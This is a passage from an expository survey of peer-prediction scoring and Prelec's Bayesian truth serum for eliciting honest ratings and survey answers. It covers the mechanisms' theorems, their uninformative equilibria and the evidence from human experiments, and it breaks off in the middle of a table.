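The basic scheme keeps all reports secret until everyone has rated, which delays the information that customers want. In an earlier working paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) scored each buyer by how well her report predicted a later buyer's. In the 2004 manuscript, the centre publishes each report at once, updates the probability that the product is good, and uses the new probability to score the next rater. If the first rater says "high", the predicted probability that the third will say "high" rises from 0.71 to 0.76 if the second says "high", and from 0.54 to 0.59 if the second says "low".

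As evidence accumulates, each new signal changes the forecast less, and the reward for honesty shrinks. After ten "high" ratings in a row, an eleventh rater who sees "low" expects her successor to say "high" with probability 0.847, compared with 0.850 if she had seen "high". Lying reduces her expected payment by only about 0.00002, so the centre would have to make payments almost 4,000 times as large as at the start to deter the same lie. Honest complaints about products with spotless records therefore require the largest payments.

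A fixed number of raters causes a different problem, because the last one has no successor to be scored against. If she does not bother to be honest, the rater before her has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the last few raters in a ring. With ten raters, the centre scores the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and keeps their reports secret until it has all three.

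### When the rater and the centre disagree

The centre can make honest reporting the rater's best strategy only if it computes the same forecast that the rater would. To do so, it needs to know how likely each type of product is and how likely each type is to produce each signal. Miller and colleagues propose estimating both from past ratings, which assumes that those ratings were honest. For example, the centre could sort products into nine classes according to whether 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of customers liked them.

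In the running example, the rater will still be honest if the centre is somewhat wrong about her beliefs. With the payments in the table above, "low" is the better report as long as she gives her peer less than a 0.63 chance of saying "high". The centre assumed a prior probability of 0.5 that the product was good. If she agrees with the centre about everything else, she will be honest as long as her own prior is between about 0.29 and 0.74.

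Lower payments and outside incentives to lie reduce this margin. In an example from Jurca and Faltings's *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, the centre believes that a product is good with probability 0.80, while a customer believes the probability is 0.82 and can gain 5% of the product's price by praising it falsely. The payments are the lowest that would keep a customer with the centre's beliefs honest, so they leave almost no margin. After a bad experience, this customer expects 8.7% of the price from lying and 8.2% from honesty.

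Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters also report their prior beliefs, so that the centre can compute the right forecast for each person. Jurca and Faltings show how a rater can exploit this. In the running example, a rater who saw "low" could claim that she had initially given the product only a 13% chance of being good, and then report "high". The centre would then compute exactly the forecast she really holds, so she loses nothing under the logarithmic rule, and a small bribe makes the lie worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prefer to ask for prior beliefs before the rater tries the product, which prevents the trick. Jurca and Faltings object that a central authority would then have to stand between buyer and seller, and that buyers would wait longer for their purchases and have more to fill in.

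### The yes-man

A rater may also know something about her peer that her rating cannot express. Suppose she saw "low" but has heard that her peer loves the brand, so she expects the peer to say "high" with probability 0.8. Saying "high" is the better choice for her once that probability exceeds 0.63, so she says "high". Miller and colleagues compare her to the yes-man in a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, an employee who has his own view of a business decision and also some idea of what the boss will think. They concede that no scoring rule can separate his own view from his idea of the boss's view in what he reports.

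They recommend asking about everything that could help a rater predict her peer's rating. On a grant panel, an economist may sense that the computer scientists will like a proposal she finds weak, so the panel can ask her for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view. A restaurant site can ask for separate ratings of food, decor and service. Other things the reviewer noticed, such as how full the room was, do no harm if they don't help her predict how others will rate those three. The centre can also withhold the peer's identity from a rater, which makes it harder for her to use any other knowledge that would help her predict the peer's rating.

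### Trusting the arithmetic

A rater who honestly reports "high" has a 29% chance of being matched with a peer who reports "low", and she then receives the worst payment in the table. Miller and colleagues worry that she will blame her honesty for the loss. Since few raters will check the proof, they propose that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system. They also cite a 1989 experiment in which people who received training and feedback learned that honesty was best under a proper scoring rule.

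More recent evidence is less encouraging. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a rule that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method that Miller and colleagues recommend for raters who dislike risk. Participants learned the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and then had to report it. All of them were told that the most accurate answer gave the best chance of winning $8. When participants could also see the odds attached to each answer, 41.5% of their answers were wrong, compared with 21.7% when they could not. Another group learned the odds gradually through feedback, and its share of wrong answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

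The odds show why people deviated. Someone who knows that one urn has a probability of 80% but answers 70% raises her chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the other urn comes up, and lowers her overall chance by only one percentage point. Danz and colleagues did not test peer prediction, but its incentives can be just as weak. In the running example, lying lowers the average payment by about 0.07, while payments vary by 0.90. Peer prediction also requires a rater to believe that her peer is honest, which the urn experiment did not. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for reports without ground truth, does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, mainly because respondents cannot follow how their answers lead to their rewards.

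## The Bayesian truth serum and its record with human respondents

The 2005 peer-prediction method requires the centre to know the common prior, but a researcher who asks a question for the first time has no past answers to estimate it from. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in *Science* in 2004, avoids this problem by asking each respondent for her own answer and a prediction of how everyone will answer. The predictions take the place of the prior.

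Prelec cites Crémer and McLean among earlier work in which whoever sets the payments must know the prior. Weaver and Prelec (2013) also contrast the serum with such work in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. The serum, too, depends on a correlation between one person's opinion and other people's, but its formula assumes nothing about how strong that correlation is.

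### Two questions and one score

Each respondent picks one of $m$ answers and predicts what share of respondents will pick each of them. Let $\bar x_k$ be the share who actually pick answer $k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for $k$ (take the logarithm of each prediction, average them and undo the logarithm). A respondent who picks answer $j$ and predicts the shares $y_1, \dots, y_m$ scores

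$$\ln\frac{\bar x_j}{\bar y_j} \;+\; \alpha \sum_k \bar x_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses.

The first term, the *information score*, is positive if more people give a respondent's answer than the group predicted, so an answer doesn't score well just because it is popular. For example, an answer chosen by 10% of people gets a positive score if the group predicted 5%, while an answer chosen by 80% gets a negative score if the group predicted 90%.

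The second term, the *prediction score*, is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise. It applies the logarithmic scoring rule to her prediction, so she does best by stating the shares she expects. In a large sample, her answer hardly changes the shares and her prediction hardly changes the geometric mean, so she can treat the two questions separately.

If a single respondent predicts that nobody will give some answer, the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer is zero, and the logarithm makes the answer's score infinite. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, avoid this by accepting no prediction below 1%.

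### Why honest answers are surprisingly common

Suppose thousands of customers rate the product from the running example. If it is good, 85% of them see "high", and if it is bad, 45% do. A customer who saw "low" expects 46% of the others to have seen "low" too. She knows those who did will also predict 46%, while those who saw "high" will predict only 29%. She therefore expects the average prediction for "low" to be about 37%, which she thinks is too low. A customer who saw "high" expects 71% of the others to say "high" and the average prediction for "high" to be 66%.

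Each customer thus expects her own answer to be more common than the group predicts, even if she believes she is in the minority. Weaver and Prelec's general explanation is that a respondent's own prediction is the best she can make, and she knows that people with other opinions will predict a lower share for her answer, so she expects the average prediction to be too low.

The exact scores depend on whether the product is good. If it is bad, 55% say "low" against a geometric mean prediction of 37.5%, and "low" scores +0.38. If it is good, only 15% say "low" against a prediction of 31%, and "low" scores −0.73. The scores for "high" are −0.30 and +0.22. Weighting these by each customer's belief that the product is good, which is 0.21 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", gives the expected information scores:

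| What the customer saw | Says "low" | Says "high" |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | +0.146 | −0.190 |
| **High** | −0.341 | +0.040 |

Both do best by being honest, and the researcher did not need to know the 0.85, the 0.45 or the 0.5 to pay them.

The general proof again uses the logarithmic rule. Call the state of the world $\theta$ (here, good or bad), and let $x_s(\theta)$ be the share of people with signal $s$ in that state. Let $P(j \mid s)$ be the probability that someone with signal $s$ gives to another person having signal $j$. If everyone is honest, the information score for answer $j$ is

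$$\ln\frac{\bar x_j}{\bar y_j} = \sum_s x_s(\theta)\, \ln\frac{x_j(\theta)}{P(j \mid s)} = \sum_s x_s(\theta)\, \ln\frac{P(\theta \mid s, j)}{P(\theta \mid s)}.$$

The second step uses Bayes' rule and requires the signals to be independent given the state. The last expression is the average, over peers, of how much more probability each would have given to the true state if she had also known the signal $j$.

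A respondent who announces $j$ is therefore scored as if she had forecast the state, even though the researcher never learns it. When her peer has signal $s$, announcing $j$ amounts to submitting the forecast $P(\cdot \mid s, j)$, which the logarithmic rule scores. If her own signal is $i$, her actual belief given the peer's signal is $P(\cdot \mid s, i)$. The rule gives the highest expected score to the forecast that matches this belief, and the denominator does not depend on her announcement, so she should announce $i$.

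### Three theorems

Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form a strict equilibrium under the serum for any positive $\alpha$. He also proved that no other equilibrium gives respondents a higher expected information score, although some can equal it. In the example, honest customers have an average information score of 0.077, but they score zero if everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone will.

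The third theorem covers $\alpha = 1$, where the total scores add up to zero, so the group as a whole cannot gain by colluding. In the truthful equilibrium, each respondent's total is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state, plus a constant that is the same for everybody. If the product is good, customers who saw "high" get a total of +0.167 and those who saw "low" get −0.948. The difference, 1.116, is $\ln(0.654/0.214)$, the logarithm of the ratio between their beliefs that the product is good. A researcher who doesn't know the true state can therefore rank respondents by how much probability they gave it.

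### A question that omits expertise

These theorems assume a sample so large that no individual affects the averages and a common prior for all respondents. They also assume that two respondents give the same answer if and only if they hold the same beliefs about how everyone else will answer. A badly worded question can violate this last condition, as Prelec showed with an art exhibition that may be original or derivative. Experts and laypeople react to it differently:

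| | Likes an original exhibition | Likes a derivative exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 70% | 10% |
| **Layperson** | 10% | 20% |

A quarter of the visitors are experts, and the prior probability that the exhibition is original is also a quarter. Overall, 25% of visitors like the exhibition if it is original, and 17.5% like it if it is derivative.

Suppose the survey asks only whether the visitor liked the exhibition. An expert who liked it is now 70% sure that it is original, so she expects many others to have liked it. For a layperson, liking it is evidence that it is not original. Her probability that it is original drops from 25% to 14%, and she expects "like" to be rarer than the group predicts. Her expected information score is −0.046 if she says she liked it and +0.008 if she says she didn't, so she can expect a higher score by lying.

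The remedy is to also ask visitors whether they are experts. Each of the survey's four possible answers then goes with a different belief about the exhibition, and honesty is again the best reply for all four groups. Miller and colleagues gave similar advice for the yes-man, but the designer can follow it only if she knows which characteristic is missing.

Real respondents also depart from the model in ways that better wording cannot fix. Weaver and Prelec doubt that people hold any belief about others' opinions that is independent of their own opinions, and they note that people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions. Researchers who use the serum have the data needed to test for a common prior, but Lehmann found no study that reported such a test. He adds that if the prior were common, asking one respondent for predictions would be enough. Later versions of the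 serum need as few as three respondents.

The belief that one's own opinion is more common than others think has better support. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who agreed expected more of their peers to agree than students who refused did. Psychologists called this the *false consensus effect* and treated it as a bias. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be a reasonable inference, because one's own opinion is a sample of one from the population.

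### Tests with invented names

Testing whether the serum makes people more honest requires questions on which lies can be detected. Weaver and Prelec asked people which items they recognised on lists of brands, historical figures, scientific terms and the like. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise "granine" or the film *School for Dogs* was lying, careless or mistaken.

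In the first experiment, 133 people on two campuses worked through 72 items. Some learned that an honesty-rewarding method, invented by an MIT professor and published in *Science*, would score their answers, and that the top-scoring third would each win $25. In the control group, a random third won $25 each. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The second experiment, with 117 students online, paid people by their score on each item and showed them the payment straight away. It also raised the bonus for claiming recognition to 25 cents.

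| Invented items that people claimed to recognise | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 20% | 24% |
| **Bonus for claiming recognition** | 42% | 55% |
| **Truth serum** | 14% | 13% |
| **Truth serum and bonus** | 14% | 16% |

Recognition of real items hardly changed under the serum, so people were not just claiming to recognize fewer items overall. The bonus for exaggerating had almost no effect on people who were also scored with the serum.

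The scores mostly rewarded the right answers. For 21 of the 24 invented items in the first experiment's serum group, claiming to recognise the item scored worse than denying it. In the second experiment, people who were better at distinguishing real items from invented ones had higher total scores, with a correlation of 0.69. One of the three lowest scorers claimed to know an obscure film called *The Deli* but not *The Big Lebowski*. However, when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had only the bonus for exaggerating, claiming to recognise invented items scored better than denying it, because the formula rewards honesty only if enough other respondents are honest.

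In another experiment, 70 people received a bonus for each item they claimed to recognise. One group was also scored with the serum, and the other signed an oath to tell the truth. The oath group claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, and the serum group claimed to recognise 21%.

### Donations and research misconduct

People surveyed about public goods are known to say they would give more than they do when the money is real. Weaver and Prelec had groups vote on whether each member should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. The figure was 47% in a hypothetical vote with the truth serum. The groups averaged only about 28 people, so the true effect could have been considerably smaller.

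Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee had found a weaker effect in a similar experiment with students in 2010. According to Lehmann, an average of 40% voted to donate when the money was real and 81% when it was not, and the serum reduced the 81% only to 66%. Telling people about the bias beforehand worked just as well.

In 2012, Prelec and two colleagues asked psychologists about their own misconduct, covering ten questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 academics at major US universities and received 2,155 responses. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not pay respondents according to their scores. Instead, they donated to charities that the respondents chose, and told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful its answers were. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

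Admissions were higher in the serum group for nine of the ten practices, but only two differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. The share who admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but there were too few cases to be conclusive. No one knows the true rates, so reading these increases as greater honesty assumes that psychologists rarely confess to things they have not done.

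### Later results with opinion surveys

Philipp Schoenegger used the serum in 2021 with seven statements on philosophical questions, such as whether torture is morally permissible. Participants who answered under the serum responded significantly differently to four of the statements than people who received a flat fee. Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the study in 2022 with 706 people in the UK, after committing in advance to their method and criteria for success. They found no significant difference for any of the seven statements, though one narrowly missed the threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.007006 against a limit of 0.007, and the design could not have detected small effects reliably. Neither study could have shown that a change in the answers made them more honest, because the researchers had no way of knowing what the participants really thought.

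In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements that most people would be reluctant to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They also registered their predictions beforehand, and expected the serum to increase agreement. Average agreement was instead lower in the two serum groups, at about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25.0 in the control group, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Paying one of the serum groups its first bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers kept their word, made no difference.

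Neville and Williams suggest that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because they knew someone would score them. Or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were socially desirable. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and some may have agreed out of habit that younger people are more productive at work. Those who thought harder about the statement might then have agreed less. We can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the participants believed. Studies that use invented names avoid this difficulty, and the serum has its best results in them.

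### The score or its announcement

In most of these studies, researchers told respondents that honesty would be rewarded but did not explain the formula. Weaver and Prelec defend this, arguing that the details could confuse people or encourage them to game the system. Lehmann calls it the *intimidation method* and compares it to an old psychology technique in which experimenters connect people to a machine and falsely tell them that it detects lies. If respondents simply believe the announcement, researchers could get the same effect without calculating any scores.

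Lehmann also objects that the promise made to respondents may be untrue. Honesty maximises a respondent's expected score only if the others are honest and the model's assumptions hold, which no researcher can guarantee in advance. He cites a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues in which honest respondents did not maximise their expected payments. He worries that people will stop trusting researchers' instructions if such promises become common.

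*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest attempt to separate the two effects. In one experiment, 3,854 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every "heads" they reported. The control group reported tails 43% of the time. Others read that an algorithm from MIT would detect truth-telling and that the top third would receive 50 cents, and they reported tails 47% of the time. They never saw a score, so only the announcement and the promised bonus can explain the improvement.

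The serum could not have worked as Prelec intended in this experiment, because everyone knows that a coin lands on heads half the time and a worker learns nothing about other workers' flips from her own. So if all the workers were honest, "heads" and "tails" would both score zero. Workers who reported more heads did predict that others would report more, but this reflects their willingness to cheat rather than how their coins landed.

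In a second experiment, workers each reported five dice rolls and were paid more for higher numbers. One group saw only the announcement, and another also saw the current score next to each possible answer. On a standard measure of how far the reports were from what fair dice would produce, the control group scored 387, the announcement group 148 and the group with visible scores 101. The difference between the last two groups was not significant on this measure, but it was when Frank and colleagues compared each worker's total. The announcement therefore accounted for most of the improvement, though the visible scores may have helped slightly.

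Schoenegger and Verheyen separated the parts of the serum differently. One group made the predictions without a bonus, and another could win the same bonus as the serum group for the "quality" of its answers. Some comparisons suggested that making predictions alone changes people's answers, perhaps because it leads them to consider other views. But no two groups differed significantly in a test that allowed for chance variation in both.

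The best evidence for the score itself comes from 27 people. Without mentioning honesty, Weaver and Prelec gave them the list of real and invented names, told them only that their pay would depend on their own and earlier participants' answers, and showed them the payment after each item. These people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the earlier serum group. By the last quarter of the list, they had the lowest rate of the three groups, though only the difference from the control group was significant. In the second experiment, the rate also fell among people with both the serum and the bonus for exaggerating, by about 18 percentage points over 60 items.

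Such learning shows that people respond to the payments once they have seen enough of them, though few surveys ask 60 similar questions and pay after each one. It doesn't show that people would reach the truthful equilibrium by themselves, because the 27 participants made no predictions and their payments came from scores that earlier, mostly honest participants had already fixed. No participant's payments depended on what the rest of the 27 did.

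Lehmann concludes that the announcement improves accuracy "slightly yet robustly", but a result that Neville and Williams published later makes "robustly" harder to defend. He also describes an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which the serum had no effect on answers about health and well-being but made people slightly less likely to accept preselected answers. The announcement seems to work best when people know the honest answer and have a reason to give another one, as with coins or unfamiliar names. It has shown no reliable benefit for attitudes, the kind of data Prelec designed the serum for.

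### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a related rule in *Nature* in 2017. It uses the same two questions to find the correct answer to a factual question on which the majority may be wrong. When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, so the *surprisingly popular* rule picks it. Prelec's laboratory calls what people know about other people's knowledge "meta-knowledge" on MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page.

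The rule can also distinguish a good product from a bad one when a majority vote cannot. Suppose the product pleases 67% of customers if it is good and 63% if it is bad. The majority says "high" in both cases. Customers predict on average that about 65% will say "high", whichever signal they saw. If only 63% do, "low" is surprisingly popular, and the product is bad. The gap is only two percentage points, so the shop would need a couple of thousand customers to be reasonably sure it is not due to chance.

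This rule combines answers but pays nobody, so respondents have no incentive to be honest. A supplier's friend could say "high" and predict that almost nobody else will, which raises the count for "high" and lowers the prediction that the count must exceed. To encourage honest answers, a shop must pay for them separately, for instance with the truth serum's score.

Lehmann counts a 2018 study by Michael Lee and colleagues among the tests of the announcement. They applied the surprisingly popular rule to predictions of American football games. They first reported that the rule did slightly better than media experts when applied to people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable". After they corrected an error, it did slightly worse, and a 2020 replication found much the same.

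## Equilibria in which reports carry no information

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium of the 2005 method assumes that the peer is honest. Suppose instead that everyone always says "high". A rater then knows what her peer will say, whatever either of them saw. With the logarithmic payments from the running example, she earns −0.34 if she also says "high" and −0.62 if she says "low". Saying "high" pays her more even if she hated the product, so this is also a strict equilibrium. It is *uninformative*, because the reports do not depend on the signals, and it pays better than honesty, which earns −0.63 on average.

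Under the scaled payments, an honest rater earns $1 on average, just enough to cover her effort. If all raters say "high" without trying the product, they each earn about $13.

"Always low" is also an equilibrium. Each rater earns −0.77 and would earn −1.24 by deviating to "high". Raters have little reason to choose this equilibrium, since they earn more by reporting honestly.

### Why one peer is not enough

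The logarithmic rule is not to blame. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain that with two possible signals, any payments that compare a rater with a single peer have this flaw. Let $A$ be the amount by which "high" pays more than "low" when the peer says "high", and $B$ the amount by which "low" pays more than "high" when the peer says "low". In the running example, honesty is a strict equilibrium only if

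$$0.712\,A > 0.288\,B \quad\text{and}\quad 0.464\,B > 0.536\,A.$$

Both can hold only if $A$ and $B$ are positive. A rater who knows what her peer will say therefore does best to say the same, which makes both constant reports equilibria. Write $\tau_H$ and $\tau_L$ for the payments when both say "high" and when both say "low". Honest raters earn on average

$$0.65\,\tau_H + 0.35\,\tau_L - 0.1875\,(A + B),$$

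where the last term is what they lose by sometimes disagreeing. This is less than the larger of $\tau_H$ and $\tau_L$, so at least one constant report always pays better than honesty. The cheapest payments for these two raters, which gave honest ones $6.69 on average, would give them $16.25 each for always saying "low".

Adding peers or changing the payments can change which uninformative equilibria exist, but cannot remove all of them. Waggoner and Chen proved that every mechanism with a finite number of possible reports has at least one uninformative equilibrium. They ignore the signals and treat the payments as an ordinary game in which each player picks a report. John Nash showed in 1951 that every such game has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose at random. If all raters play that equilibrium regardless of their signals, no rater can gain by using her own signal, because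 the other raters' reports do not depend on what they saw.

### The rivals to honesty

Kong and colleagues worked out every equilibrium of the 2005 method for two signals. There are between seven and nine, and in each of them all raters use the same strategy. The list depends only on the break-even point, the probability of a "high" peer at which a rater is indifferent between her two possible reports. In the running example this is 0.63, and there are seven equilibria:

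| Raters who saw "high" say | Raters who saw "low" say | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| "high" | "high" | −0.34 |
| "high" | "high" 20% of the time, otherwise "low" | −0.59 |
| **"high"** | **"low"** | **−0.63** |
| "high" 47% of the time, otherwise "low" | "high" | −0.65 |
| "high" 63% of the time, otherwise "low" | "high" 63% of the time, otherwise "low" | −0.68 |
| "high" 88% of the time, otherwise "low" | "low" | −0.69 |
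| "low" | "low" | −0.77 |

Three of the seven equilibria are uninformative. In two of them everybody always gives the same report, and in the third everybody says "high" 63% of the time, whatever they saw. In the other three rivals to honesty, raters with one of the signals always give the same report and raters with the other choose at random, so the shop still learns something from the reports. If raters suppress a fifth of their complaints, as they do in one of these three, they agree more often and all earn more on average than they would by reporting honestly. The equilibria with random choices are fragile, however, because they require some raters to be exactly indifferent. If peers became slightly more likely to say "high", those raters would want to say "high" every time.

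A different rival to honest reporting, not in this table, is for everyone to swap the labels, saying "low" after seeing "high" and "high" after seeing "low". These reports contain as much information as honest ones, but a shop that takes them literally will recommend the bad products.

Swapping fails in the running example because "high" signals are more common than "low" ones. If everyone else swaps, a rater who saw "low" believes that her peer also saw "low", and will therefore say "high", with probability 0.46. This is below the break-even point of 0.63, so she prefers to truthfully say "low".

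The shop loses this protection if its payments stay the same when all the labels are exchanged. Let $\pi$ be the exchange, so that $\pi(\text{high}) = \text{low}$ and $\pi(\text{low}) = \text{high}$, and suppose that

$$\tau_i\big(\pi(r), \pi(r_{-i})\big) = \tau_i(r, r_{-i})$$

for all reports. If the other raters apply $\pi$ to their signals, then reporting $\pi(a)$ earns a rater exactly what reporting $a$ would earn her among honest raters. If honesty is the best reply to honesty, swapping must be the best reply to swapping, and it pays the same. No choice of payments with this symmetry can avoid the problem. The same argument covers every relabelling of a longer scale, and five stars can be relabelled in 119 ways.

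The 2005 method breaks the symmetry by using the prior. If the product instead pleased 75% of customers when good and 25% when bad, "high" and "low" would be equally common, the payments would be symmetric, and the swapped equilibrium would return.

### Removing the bad equilibria or paying less for them

In 2005, Jurca and Faltings proposed including some trusted raters who always report honestly, an approach that Waggoner and Chen list among the common remedies. With the logarithmic payments, this breaks "always high" only if a rater who saw "low" believes that her peer will say "high" with a probability below 0.63. Trusted raters would have to make up more than 80% of the peers.

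Jurca and Faltings's 2009 scheme compares each rater with several others at once. Honest customers rarely agree unanimously, since even a good product sometimes disappoints, so the scheme pays most for agreeing with all but one of the other raters. For honesty to be an equilibrium, "low" must pay more than "high" for some number $n_1$ of "high" reports among the others, and "high" must pay more for some larger number $n_2$. To break the two constant equilibria, $n_1$ must be at least one and $n_2$ must be less than the number of other raters. This is impossible with only two other raters, so the scheme needs at least four raters in total.

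Their formula gives these payments for four raters of the running example, if a lie should cost about a dollar:

| "High" reports among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater says "low"** | 0 | $13.23 | 0 | 1 cent |
| **Rater says "high"** | 1 cent | 0 | $10.25 | 0 |

Honest raters earn $3.73 on average. If everyone says "high", nobody earns anything, and each rater could gain a cent by saying "low" instead, so this is not an equilibrium. Swapping the labels is not an equilibrium either.

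However, three raters who always say "high" and one who always says "low" are in equilibrium. The three earn $10.25 each. The fourth earns one cent, and would earn nothing if she switched to "high". Jurca and Faltings's guarantee covers only cases in which everyone follows the same strategy. They argue that a plan in which everyone does the same thing is the easiest to spread, for example through a public blog, whereas a plan with different roles requires somebody to know who the raters are and assign the roles.

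A cheaper version keeps the bad equilibria but makes them pay slightly less than honesty. In Jurca and Faltings's example of customers reviewing a plumber, an honest report costs $1.82 on average if honesty must be the only equilibrium of its kind, and $1.30 if honesty only has to pay more than the other equilibria. Both versions assume that there are two signals, the centre knows the prior, and raters agree on a strategy before they see their signals and cannot pay one another. Jurca and Faltings also ignore strategies that involve random choices, which they consider too complicated for raters to use.

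Kong and colleagues include random strategies and make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium. They first choose the scoring rule that gives honesty the largest lead over the other informative equilibria. In the running example, this rule pays $1 when two raters match on "low", 59 cents when they match on "high", and nothing when they differ. Honest raters then earn 43.7 cents on average, about a cent more than in the next-best informative equilibria. Raters who always say "low" still earn the full dollar, so the method needs a second step.

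The second step is to fine a rater whenever *all the others* give the same report. Her own report doesn't affect whether she pays the fine, so her incentives and the equilibria stay the same. Raters who all say "low" pay the fine every time, while honest raters pay it only when the others happen to agree, which occurs about 1.6% of the time with 22 raters in the running example. A fine of 60 cents reduces the average payment to 40 cents for "always low" but only to 42.7 cents for honesty.

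With fewer than 22 raters, honest ones would agree by chance too often for Kong and colleagues' guarantee to apply, and they note that with only two raters no such scheme can work. They also have to assume that there are two signals, positively correlated and not equally common, and that the centre knows the prior. And even under these assumptions, honesty's lead over the nearest rival is only about a cent. (Later mechanisms make constant reports unprofitable by comparing answers across many tasks.)

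### Trick or treat

None of this theory predicts which equilibrium people will choose. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser thought honesty would be the natural choice, because raters can seldom communicate and may prefer to tell the truth. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this with almost 2,000 players on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their paper, *Trick or Treat*, describes the first controlled online experiment with a peer-prediction mechanism.

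The players took the role of children collecting sweets on Halloween. They visited a house that was equally likely to be either of two types. Each player privately received either M&M's or gummy bears, and the probability of M&M's was 0.2 at one type of house and 0.7 at the other. A clown then asked the players what they had received and paid them according to their answers. The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round. A fifth group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round.

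| Payment rule | Honesty expects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Three players:** $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears | $0.91 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, 5% or fewer with everyone honest |
| **Three players:** $1.50 for any match | $0.98 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, under 4% with everyone honest |
| **Four players:** unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | Under 5% settled on three constant claims against one, none on honesty |
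| **Four players:** unanimous claims pay $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% ended with unanimous claims, none with everyone honest |
| **One player:** flat payment | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

In the first version, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's, so many players found the best-paid equilibrium during play. In the second, both constant claims paid the same, and players favoured gummy bears. Several said afterwards that they had noticed gummy bears were more common.

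The two versions with four players are close to the repairs that Jurca and Faltings proposed. They stopped players from settling on unanimous claims, but only 16% to 20% of players were honest throughout. In the third version, over half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they could not work out what the complicated payments rewarded. An honest equilibrium may therefore have little effect on people who cannot see why honesty would pay.

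The comparison with flat pay is less clear. Honesty took no effort in this game because the sweet appeared on the screen. Gao and colleagues suggest that players with a flat payment made the easiest choice. Real reviewers have to work to find the honest answer, and a flat fee gives them no reason to do so. The flat-pay group also played alone, so it had no one to imitate or coordinate with. Both differences could account for part of the gap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixed groups playing many rounds may behave differently from strangers who meet once, and propose reshuffling the players in every round.

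Kong and colleagues reply that the players saw only the payments and were not told that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have every reason to tell them. The instructions stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. Experience with the Bayesian truth serum suggests that telling them about the equilibrium would have helped, at least for a while.

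Garcin and Faltings (2014) report a more favourable result from *Swissnoise*, a live polling platform where peer prediction performed similarly to prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Their test shows that peer prediction can produce useful answers in practice, but it did not recreate the setting where Gao and colleagues saw coordination, a small repeated game with a payment table in front of the players.

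### What agreement can elicit

Paying people for agreeing with each other has the same uninformative equilibria, and the best equilibrium it guarantees may be no better than these. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, formalize the claim that such payments elicit only common knowledge. They describe what each player knows by grouping the possible states of the world that she cannot tell apart. The players' common knowledge is the finest grouping for which both can always tell which group contains the true state.

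If both players give the answer that this common knowledge supports, their answers always match, and either player would earn less by giving a different one. This is therefore a strict equilibrium for any question, and the payer doesn't need to know anything about the players' beliefs. But the two raters' only common knowledge is the prior, so if the shop asks them which signal is more likely, this equilibrium is the same as everyone always saying "high".

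Players may not even reach the answer that common knowledge supports. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, the correct answer is A in the first of three states and B in the other two:

| State | Probability | Correct answer | First player knows | Second player knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.40 | A | It is state 1 | It is state 1 or 2 |
| **2** | 0.35 | B | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 1 or 2 |
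| **3** | 0.25 | B | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 3 |

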